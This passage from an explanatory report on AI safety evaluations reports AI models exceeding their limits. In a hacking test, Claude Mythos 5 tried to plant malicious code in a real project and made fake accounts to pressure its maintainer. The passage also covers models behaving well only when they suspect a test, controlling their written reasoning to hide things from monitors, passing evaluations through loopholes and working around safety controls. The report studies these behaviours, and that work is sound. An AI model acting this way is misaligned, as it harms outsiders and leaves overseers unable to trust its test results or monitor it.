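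By 2026, leading developers were publishing far more, in system cards of a couple of hundred pages. Anthropic reported declines for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which is evidence against the suspicion that it publishes only good news. Companies remain difficult to compare because they use different threat models, numbers of attempts and judges. Ulurmak and Kurban found no multidimensional safety protocol that was applied consistently across frontier models. Many of the new tests are also private, so outsiders can't rerun them. Independent leaderboards fill only part of the gap. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no HELM Safety results for GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max.

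Developers can reasonably drop a saturated test when they want to rank models, but they could still report it as a pass/fail regression test. To rule out cherry-picking, they would have to announce their tests before training ends and list every test they ran.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will have a low escape rate but may still be dangerous. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Instead, it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had hijacked the model or asked it to attack an outsider. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the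 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

Mythos 5's published scores had given little sign of this problem. In June, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result so far on an external hijacking benchmark and behaved about as well overall as Claude Opus 4.8. Hijacking tests measure whether a model obeys an attacker, so they could not have revealed the problem.

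In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often eight models would attack an outsider. They also read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to learn why it held back when it did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
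|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

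The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 did not attack, mainly because it predicted failure, so it might attack if the task were easier. The rates for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as the models became more capable, which is consistent with this explanation.

Opus 5.5 and the other Claude models released after Mythos 5 gave better reasons for holding back. But they also suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they act as intended and respect their limits, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better aligned or better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

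A little arithmetic shows what would settle it. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, does so in a share *s* of runs, and attacks at a rate *b* in the rest. The measured rate is then

(1 − s) × b.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as dangerous as Mythos 5 in runs where it did not suspect a test, so that *b*, the rate of dangerous behavior in those runs, was about 60%. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to reach a measured rate of 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 80% of runs, *b* would be 1.5%, and most of the improvement would be real.

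*s* is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its reasoning, though the question may have prompted some of those answers. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

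A second experiment gives more reason for caution about the low rates. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the original incident, stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and let seven models continue from there in a simulation. Six of them often continued the attack, even in versions where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm a real person. The six include Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, whose rates in the 100 challenges were 1% or less. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because in the second the attack was already under way when the models took over. Still, a near-zero rate in one set of scenarios doesn't carry over to every other. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test.

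Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case the 32% figure overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated, but they were real people.

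Newer models do not always recognize tests more often than older ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research, found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention, unprompted, that it was being tested.

Data from ordinary use is the best way to tell whether a model behaves better or has become better at recognising tests, because it gives the model fewer signs of a test. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. This improvement is much smaller than some of those on purpose-built tests, but it is more believable. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer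 than 0.01% of completions. A figure like this can show whether models are improving once the company publishes the same measure, from the same monitor, for several models in a row.

Testers can also vary how realistic a scenario is and check whether the failure rate rises as the signs of a test disappear. They can also read the transcripts to see how a model passed. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI searched its old records for agents that had passed tests by exploiting loopholes. On one internal hacking benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained such a success, which had counted toward the score as if it showed skill.

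A bank faces a milder version of the same problem. If every hostile document in its suite belongs to a customer called Test User with a balance of 1,000, a new model may behave better on the suite than with real customers, even if it has learned nothing about banking security. The bank could give its test accounts realistic histories. It could also replay some real conversations with the personal details replaced, and check whether the old and new models differ as much on those conversations as on the suite.
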